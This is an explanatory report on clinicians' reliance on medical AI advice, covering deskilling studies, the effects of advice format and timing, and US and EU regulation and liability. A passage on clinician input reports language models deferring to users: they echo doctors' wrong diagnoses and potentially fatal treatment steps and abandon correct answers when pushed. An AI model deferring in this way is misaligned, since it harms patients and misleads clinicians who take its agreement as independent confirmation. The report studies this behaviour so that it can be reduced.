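Two later studies found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

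| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

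Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the AI is gone, as one would expect of a habit. The Norwegian study also used a different product and measure of detection.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) covered a longer period, three years, at one centre in Japan where half the examination rooms had AI. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised. Many of the doctors would probably have improved over three years anyway, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

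Together, the three studies give weak evidence that alternating between AI and unaided work lowers unaided performance, and no good evidence of permanent damage. These findings may be less relevant to hospitals where AI is almost always on. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 doctors in the US veterans' health system. About three-quarters used AI in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. Doctors who use AI this often get little unaided practice, although they may also seldom need to work without it.

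Loss of skill would damage role separation most, because a radiologist who rarely reads ordinary scans may become worse at recognising the unusual ones that the AI passes on.

Trainees could be affected differently, because they may never acquire the skill. The less experienced doctors in Norway had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had already learned the basics. The Japanese study excluded patients examined by novices, and all the Polish doctors were highly experienced. None of the three studies can show how well doctors who have had AI since their first examination will manage without it.

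## Whether the form and timing of advice protect judgement

Any AI a hospital buys will sometimes be wrong, but the hospital can choose how to word the advice, when to show it and what to show with it. Some of these choices make clinicians follow advice less often, whether it is right or wrong, while others may help them tell right advice from wrong.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and gets 20 in every 100 wrong. If a change of wording makes clinicians follow it 10 percentage points less often, whether it is right or wrong, they avoid two mistakes and make eight new ones. Making clinicians follow all advice less often by the same amount reduces mistakes only when more than half of the advice is wrong, but a measure that makes them doubt mainly the wrong advice can reduce mistakes even when the AI is far more accurate than that.

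### Flags and recommendations

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians to respond to eight calls to a fictional crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the call mentioned that he was Muslim.

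Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice appeared either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag for risk of violence. Given the participants' instructions, the two versions contained the same information.

Without advice, clinicians treated men alike regardless of race or religion. With biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the call didn't mention. With biased flags, neither difference was significant. The other participants responded similarly.

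Adam and colleagues also measured how much a suggestion to call the police raised clinicians' odds of doing so:

| | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 2.74 times | 2.82 times |
| Flag | 1.57 times | 0.87 times (no clear effect) |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police for 30% of patients, a recommendation from the unbiased model raises that to 54%, and a flag raises it to 40%. Presenting advice as flags therefore seems to have weakened the unbiased model's influence too, though chance could explain the difference between 54% and 40%. Clinicians ignored the biased model's flags altogether, perhaps because it suggested the police implausibly often. *Owning Decisions* warns that descriptive output can be as slanted as a recommendation. The biased flags were that slanted, but they did less harm because clinicians felt freer to disregard them.

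The experiment shows that flags kept decisions even-handed, but it can't show whether the flags made decisions more accurate, because nobody determined which calls needed the police.

Mastrianni and colleagues did measure accuracy, and their results seem to favour recommendations. They gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians heard a spoken report of about a minute and a half and had 30 seconds more to answer. Depending on the case, they had no AI, a display that organised the findings and highlighted abnormal ones, or the same display with recommendations added at the end of the report. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The 816 usable decisions gave these results:

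| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Information v. no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendation v. no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information and recommendation v. information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Only the middle result is statistically significant. The full package outperformed no support, but the experiment doesn't show that adding the recommendation to the information helped.

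The timing of the answers also casts doubt on the apparent advantage of recommendations. When clinicians settled on an answer during the spoken report, they were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in those with information alone. No recommendation had appeared by then and the two displays were still the same, so part of the apparent advantage must have another cause, perhaps chance or easier cases. For about a third of the decisions, clinicians had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after a correct recommendation, and switched to a wrong answer twice after an incorrect one.

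The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because both are consistent with recommendations influencing clinicians more than information does. In the crisis-line experiment, the advice that mattered was biased, so less influence was better. In the trauma experiment, most of the advice was right and clinicians had little time to work out the answer from a display, so more influence was probably better. To settle which format works better, researchers would need to give many more clinicians both formats, with a realistic mix of right and wrong advice and a known correct answer for each case.

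### Advice that doctors adapt

A larger experiment suggests that doctors can make good use of a poor recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care doctors to choose the next four hours of treatment for up to six complicated sepsis patients. The AI used records of similar past patients to estimate the risk of death under each treatment. Five experts who had not seen its advice rated every treatment, and the researchers counted a decision as optimal if no other treatment had a higher rating.

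| What the doctor saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if doctors had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors did significantly better when the AI recommended a treatment than when it listed options to avoid. No format was significantly better than no AI, so the recommendation's nine-point gain over no AI may be due to chance. Although the recommended treatment was usually not the best choice, doctors' performance clearly didn't fall to the AI's level.

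Doctors often adapted the AI's recommendation. For example, a doctor might accept the advice on fluids but change the advice on drugs that raise blood pressure. When the recommendation was poor, 39% of decisions were one step away from it, compared with 26% when doctors had no AI. When it was good, the share was 21%, compared with 49% without AI. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of them were in the group with a single recommendation.

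Doctors also over-relied on the advice to some extent. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 27% of decisions when they had seen the recommendation, compared with 8% when they hadn't, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

The doctors could adapt the advice because they had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from. Participants in the crisis-line experiment had two options, so they could only accept or reject the advice. A recommendation may therefore be riskier for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to operate, than for one with many intermediate options, such as how much fluid to give.

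The result counts against the idea that less directive advice always protects judgement better. All three formats named treatments, so the study did not test purely descriptive output. The result also shows the limits of testing software on past records. In 6,928 such records, following the AI's plans was associated with better outcomes than following the doctors' own decisions, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complicated case.

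Offering several options did not help these doctors spot poor advice, and some found conflicting options frustrating. Yet *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* reports a trial of 402 primary care doctors in which 62% of those offered two or more alternatives to their current plan chose an alternative, compared with 44% of those offered only one. All the alternatives were appropriate, so the trial shows how to make good advice more persuasive, but not what a list of bad options would do.

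### Who gives an opinion first

Clinicians who form a view before they see the AI's should be harder to mislead. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared doctors who saw the AI's analysis from the start with doctors who answered first and could then revise. The seventy doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. It gave its own analysis, listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

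Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they made their own assessment first. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

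The AI alone scored about 87%, and when the software is better than the doctor, its influence usually helps. The trial included too little bad advice to show whether deciding first protects against it, so the result doesn't refute the case for deciding first.

Experiments with worse advice have had mixed results. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a trial with 240 trainee teachers, where half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. Trainees who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to be misled. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three measures meant to force independent thought failed to reduce bias from the AI, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking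 and may need the help most.

Doctors who decide before consulting AI can still change their minds, according to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), although deciding first could also make them cling to a wrong answer. In the trial, fifty doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered four questions and then consulted GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman. The trial had no group that reconsidered without AI, so a second look may explain some of the gain.

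The software could easily have confirmed the doctors' mistakes. At first, only 12% of them correctly chose to send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 gave the right answer during the trial, but by May 2024, versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test for the same patient.

Pathologists were less willing to change their minds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that they were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether right or wrong. Automation bias in its purest form occurred in only about 7% of cases. A pathologist reading a slide relies on trained perception, while a doctor unsure of a guideline may welcome a reminder, so deciding before seeing the AI's advice may affect the two kinds of work differently.

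### When a doctor's opinion steers the AI

Letting the doctor go first has another drawback if the doctor types that first opinion into a language model, because the model's analysis may then be less independent. In a sample of 58 cases from their trial, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the doctor did, although the researchers had told the model to do its own analysis.

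Agreement between a doctor and an AI is much less informative when the AI sometimes repeats the doctor's answer. Suppose the doctor is right about 70% of patients on a yes-or-no question and the AI is right about 80%. If they judge independently, they are right 90% of the time when they agree. If the AI instead repeats the doctor's answer for half the patients and judges the rest independently, they agree more often but are right only 78% of the time when they do. The doctor can't tell from the screen whether the AI judged independently or repeated their answer.

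*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on 61 published cases with 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed each case alone, then again with a doctor's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. When an expert's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain presumably came from copying the list. When the doctor's list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model.

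Some models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the proposed steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

Models that resist bad arguments tend to resist good ones too. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when researchers argued for a plausible wrong one, and it always corrected a wrong diagnosis when they argued for the right one. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction just 26–28% of the time. Making a model less deferential indiscriminately therefore has the same drawback as doing so with a clinician, because good advice is rejected along with bad.

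Lopez and colleagues tested a more selective remedy, adding a statement that the doctor was not confident in the reasoning. In the three models tested this way, the statement restored their ability to include the right diagnosis after a misleading list, and they still benefited from an expert's list. Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

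A hospital can avoid much of the problem by running the software before the doctor enters an opinion and hiding the result until the doctor has answered. Neither opinion then influences the other. However, the software's opinion is not fully independent if it reads the patient's notes, which contain earlier doctors' opinions. If an earlier doctor wrote that the woman on the surgical ward had a fast pulse because she was dehydrated, a language model may repeat that explanation, and the next doctor may take it for independent confirmation.

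### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

Hospitals can also tell clinicians how far to trust each piece of advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 doctors, all trained to use AI, to two groups. Both groups saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

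Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may recover a worthwhile share of the loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different doctors and software versions.

The overall score doesn't show how the cues worked. Red lights may have made doctors doubt incorrect recommendations, or green lights may have made them more willing to accept correct ones. Doctors also saw the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case lights together, so either could have produced the benefit.

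The lights are also more than a nudge, because they add assessments from three other models. This should work well on planted errors, which ChatGPT did not make and other models can often detect. Real errors may be harder to catch, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Suppose ten recommendations in 100 are dangerously wrong. If the other models detect nine, one gets a green light. If they detect only five, the other five get a green light, and a doctor who has learned to trust the lights may check those five less carefully than before. A trial with naturally occurring errors would show how serious this problem is.

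### Explanations

A 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues gave early evidence against many developers' hope that explanations would let clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. In the trial, explanations did not protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports that such a model's predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%.

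An explanation is most useful when it makes the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that dermatologists, who can check the mole themselves, diagnosed more accurately with explained predictions than with predictions alone. By contrast, telling a nurse that a risk score is based partly on a patient's age and pulse does little to help the nurse check whether the score is right.

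Language models can produce explanations in ordinary prose, which may be easier to follow and easier to believe. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A bare diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance.

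The explanation does not fully account for this result, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. They were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. Among cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the explanation may have helped somewhat.

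When the first item on a ranked list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63–80% of the time, compared with 25–31% for wrong advice in the other formats. This was surprising because listing alternatives is standard medical practice for avoiding a hasty diagnosis. The comparison isn't exact, since the list was wrong about more cases than the other formats were, but it suggests that listing alternatives offers little protection when the software ranks them and argues for each. Miller's evaluative AI differs because it also gives the evidence against each possibility.

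Medical training seems to make AI explanations less dangerous. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with AI. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, accuracy among members of the public fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if a language model also explained it. The explanations often made them more confident in the wrong answer.

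The doctors resisted wrong advice much better, though accounts of the study differ on how well. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead them, while Columbia DBMI says the effect shrinks sharply with training but doesn't disappear. Adding explanations to the AI's answer did not make the doctors more accurate, but it did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This helps because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order another test. Both advantages may be weaker outside a clinician's own field.

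### What each measure costs

Doctors take longer when they decide before seeing the AI's advice. In Everett's trial, they spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they went first and 631 when the AI did. Among those who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, which adds up to about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 such patients. Explanations also take time to read. In Spitzer's experiment, the step-by-step version averaged 189 words per case, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. Traffic lights can be read at a glance, but a hospital has to pay for several models to assess each answer. Replacing recommendations with information did not measurably save the trauma clinicians time.

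Deciding first is harder to arrange on a ward, because alerts are meant to reach people who haven't yet formed an opinion. A hospital can still have staff judge the cause of the problem before they see the software's suggestion. A page could ask a nurse to see the woman on the surgical ward without mentioning infection, and the software could reveal its suggested cause after the nurse has recorded an assessment. Duke's deterioration page already leaves the nurse free to work out what is wrong, because it gives no reason for the warning. But when treatment is urgent, withholding a correct suggestion of sepsis could delay antibiotics.

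Measures that make people think for themselves also reduce the benefit of correct advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which such measures reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Deciding before seeing the advice therefore loses more of the benefit as the software improves. It is less certain that explanations reduce the benefit. In the skin study, doctors' accuracy improved by 17.7% with explained advice and by 25.8% with the answer alone, but this difference was not significant. Traffic lights would cause a similar loss if red lights discouraged doctors from following correct advice.

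Clinicians may also reject a safeguard they find annoying. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures that best reduce over-reliance often frustrate users or seem cumbersome to them. Mastrianni and colleagues cite eye doctors who disliked having to justify certain decisions to the software. Information without a recommendation can irritate clinicians too. One emergency doctor shown a "medium risk" label asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" In the sepsis experiment, 23 participants said they would rather see what to do than what to avoid.

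Clinicians may not mind deciding before they see the AI's advice if they get something useful in return. In Everett's trial, 95% of the doctors who answered first said they would use the tool in their daily work, almost the same share as among those who saw the AI's analysis first. They had volunteered for a study of AI, and the tool gave them a detailed critique of their own reasoning. A hospital that only adds a compulsory box to fill in before the advice appears should expect clinicians to like it less, and some will type anything to get past it.

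## What regulators and courts ask of the AI and of the clinician

Regulators and courts limit hospitals' choice between these arrangements. Regulators decide which advisory software needs official review, and courts decide who pays when a patient is harmed. Both expect the clinician to exercise independent judgement, but a clinician who departs from the software's advice and is wrong can fare worse in court than one who followed it.

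### Four conditions for staying outside US device law

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
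3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers can use it to see what the agency intends to enforce.

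The first criterion depends on the kind of data the software analyses, not on how strongly it advises. A program that only highlights an abnormality on a scan is a device, so all software that looks for strokes and lung clots on scans is a device. Software that reads a patient's record and ranks the treatment options can stay outside device law. FDA (2026) gives prioritised lists of glaucoma treatments and chemotherapy drugs as examples.

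Under the third criterion, software may inform a clinician's judgement but may not replace or direct it. In 2022 the FDA took this to mean that software had to offer more than one option. Software that offers a single recommendation still fails the criterion, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may name one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. National Law Review points out that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

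RAPS's *Legal expert* quotes the FDA's earlier concern that a single answer might cause more automation bias than a list. Later evidence gives that concern little support. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice much more often when it came first in a ranked list than when it was the only answer.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe in plain language how they developed the software, what data it uses and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show which facts about the patient matter and which are missing. Two of the FDA's examples are lists of treatment options that differ mainly in what the doctor can check. The list for kidney failure passes because it identifies the guidelines behind it and shows how the patient matches them. The list for depression fails because the doctor can't get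 the full studies or see which ones best fit the patient.

This test covers whether a clinician could check the product's reasoning, but a doctor with access to every study may not open any of them. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but a product can pass without evidence that doctors review its reasoning.

### Why urgent advice counts as a device

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its basis. The FDA illustrates this with pairs of similar products:

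| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does the same for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

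*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirms that all three products on the right fail the fourth criterion. The two cardiovascular products can use the same data. A doctor who learns that a patient has a high long-term risk can look up the evidence before the next appointment, but a warning about the next 24 hours may leave no time for that.

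US law regulates urgent prompts to clinicians more strictly than many recommendations. For the woman on the surgical ward, software that only displays her readings is not regulated as a medical device. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, and so is software that uses hourly oxygen and pulse readings to warn of deterioration. A program that suggests an antibiotic for her might not be regulated, unless its manufacturer intends it for emergencies such as sepsis.

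That partly matches the concerns of people who would leave urgency to the clinician. But if software fails a criterion, the FDA regulates it as a device rather than banning it, so the manufacturer may need clearance or approval before selling it. Supporters of prompts have reason to welcome this, since hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers showed how poorly it performed.

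The FDA has never defined "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes. It counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical without giving any period, although the cardiovascular example might suggest a limit of 24 hours. The FDA accepts software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests intravenous fluids. CONCERN's coloured icon, which predicts deterioration within 24 hours, would probably count as time-critical even though it doesn't interrupt anyone.

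### What moved between 2022 and 2026

In 2022 the FDA considered time pressure and automation bias under the third criterion, when deciding whether software directed a clinician's judgement. In 2026 it moved both to the fourth criterion.

Lawyers described the change in conflicting ways. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* treats it as a retreat that lets more software avoid device rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) places time pressure under both the third and fourth criteria, while Covington thinks the overall approach is the same but has moved. Covington's reading fits the final text best. The 6 January version still had a stray reference to time-critical decisions under the third criterion, but the FDA deleted it on 29 January. Faruq and Deoras have since confirmed that time pressure counts only under the fourth, although several of the FDA's examples still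 give a combined reason for failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

Moving time pressure out of the third criterion probably matters because the FDA's new tolerance for single recommendations covers only failures to meet that criterion. If time pressure had stayed there, the manufacturer of a program that predicts heart attacks in the next 24 hours could have argued that the tolerance applied to it.

### One conference paper from 2004

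The FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people lack the time to consider other information. Its only source for this claim is a 2004 paper from an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference. Cooley objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. An industry group, the CDS Coalition, had earlier asked the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance. According to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, the group argued that the agency was exceeding its authority by regulating medical practice.

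Medical experiments since 2004 give good evidence that clinicians can over-rely on automated advice, even though the citation for that claim is thin. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a pooled analysis in which wrong advice from decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

It is less certain that urgency makes this worse. In the experiment behind *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement 38 times in the 560 assisted estimates, while AI advice corrected a wrong judgement 29 times.

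Time pressure made the harmful reversals more severe, with final estimates further from the truth, but not more frequent. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, reliance in these cases averaged 0.58 without time pressure and 0.65 with it. The time limit had no significant effect on accuracy overall, so it may have been too mild to resemble an emergency. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites two experiments outside medicine with conflicting results: people under time pressure relied on automation more in one and less in the other.

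The FDA therefore overstates the evidence that haste makes people more trusting, but its rule doesn't depend on that premise. The statutory test is whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, and a nurse with two minutes to act can't read a validation study. Doctors also act on urgent potassium results without checking how the laboratory produced them, but the software that generates those results is a regulated device.

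### Human oversight in Europe and in US states

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority.

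These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. The European Parliament says the delay allows time to prepare the necessary standards and support.

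The duties could change again before then. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission may limit the Act's requirements where laws on products such as medical devices already contain similar ones. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

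Under US device law, it matters whether the clinician has the time and information to check the software. The EU oversight duty applies whether or not a decision is urgent, and it relies partly on people knowing that they may defer too much. That knowledge may not protect them, since planted errors misled even the doctors trained in AI in Qazi's trial.

Article 14 does not require a clinician to make every decision, so it allows some separation of roles under supervision. Some US states are stricter. A 2025 Illinois law forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis but requires them to review the records the AI creates. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act bars insurers from denying or delaying care as medically unnecessary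 unless a physician or another qualified professional makes that decision. Utah has been more permissive in its prescribing pilots.

### A missed bleed, read once or twice

Regulators mostly act before a patient is harmed, and courts act afterwards. In both the US and Germany, a patient suing for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. US juries typically decide whether the care was reasonable after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, a court-appointed expert's opinion often settles the question.

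Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a public verdict, so researchers use invented ones. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment from March 2026 in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. The AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist disagreed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

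Some participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, and nearly 75% of them found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The others were told that the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, and 53% of them found a failure. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

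The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. The experiment doesn't show whether participants gave credit for the independent first opinion or just for the extra effort, because the second version included both. Participants also judged a short written case individually, without hearing rival experts or deliberating as a jury.

The finding gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors judge first. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce a practice's liability for a missed finding. The extra work could be modest if doctors reread only flagged scans. The embolism software in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study flagged about 11% of scans, so fully rereading those would add about 11% to reading time.

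Having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's output is harder to combine with urgency ranking. A radiologist who sees that a scan has been moved up the queue already knows that the software flagged it, so the first reading is no longer independent. Judging first is also not clearly more accurate, since Everett's trial found no gain from it. A hospital could therefore adopt it mainly because it is easier to defend in court.

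### When the public blames the hospital

Patients may also blame the hospital. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments from 2026 on reactions to injuries caused by medical care. People held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to say they would take legal action when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was involved.

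The researchers then compared three ways of working: the AI did the main task with limited oversight, a doctor reviewed the AI's output, or a doctor combined the AI's input with an independent assessment. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less inclined to complain, when the doctor had made an independent assessment.

Like the mock-jury result, this finding favours doctors who form a separate opinion, and it should caution hospitals that want to hand whole cases to AI. But what people say they would do after reading a story is weak evidence of how many would sue. The researchers also suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That would mislead patients if the doctor only had time to sign, and it would leave the doctor as the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues warned about.

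### The price of overruling the software

Legal scholars once worried that malpractice law would deter doctors from following AI, particularly when it recommended something unusual. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors.

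Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Sorting the average ratings by the dose she received shows what agreeing with the AI was worth:

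| Dose given | Doctor and AI | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, participants rated the doctor who agreed with the AI higher in all six comparisons, though two of the differences could be due to chance. US adults rated even a doctor who gave standard care about 0.4 points lower if that meant overruling the AI. The differences are small, and every average is above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find even the overruling doctors reasonable. They answered in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

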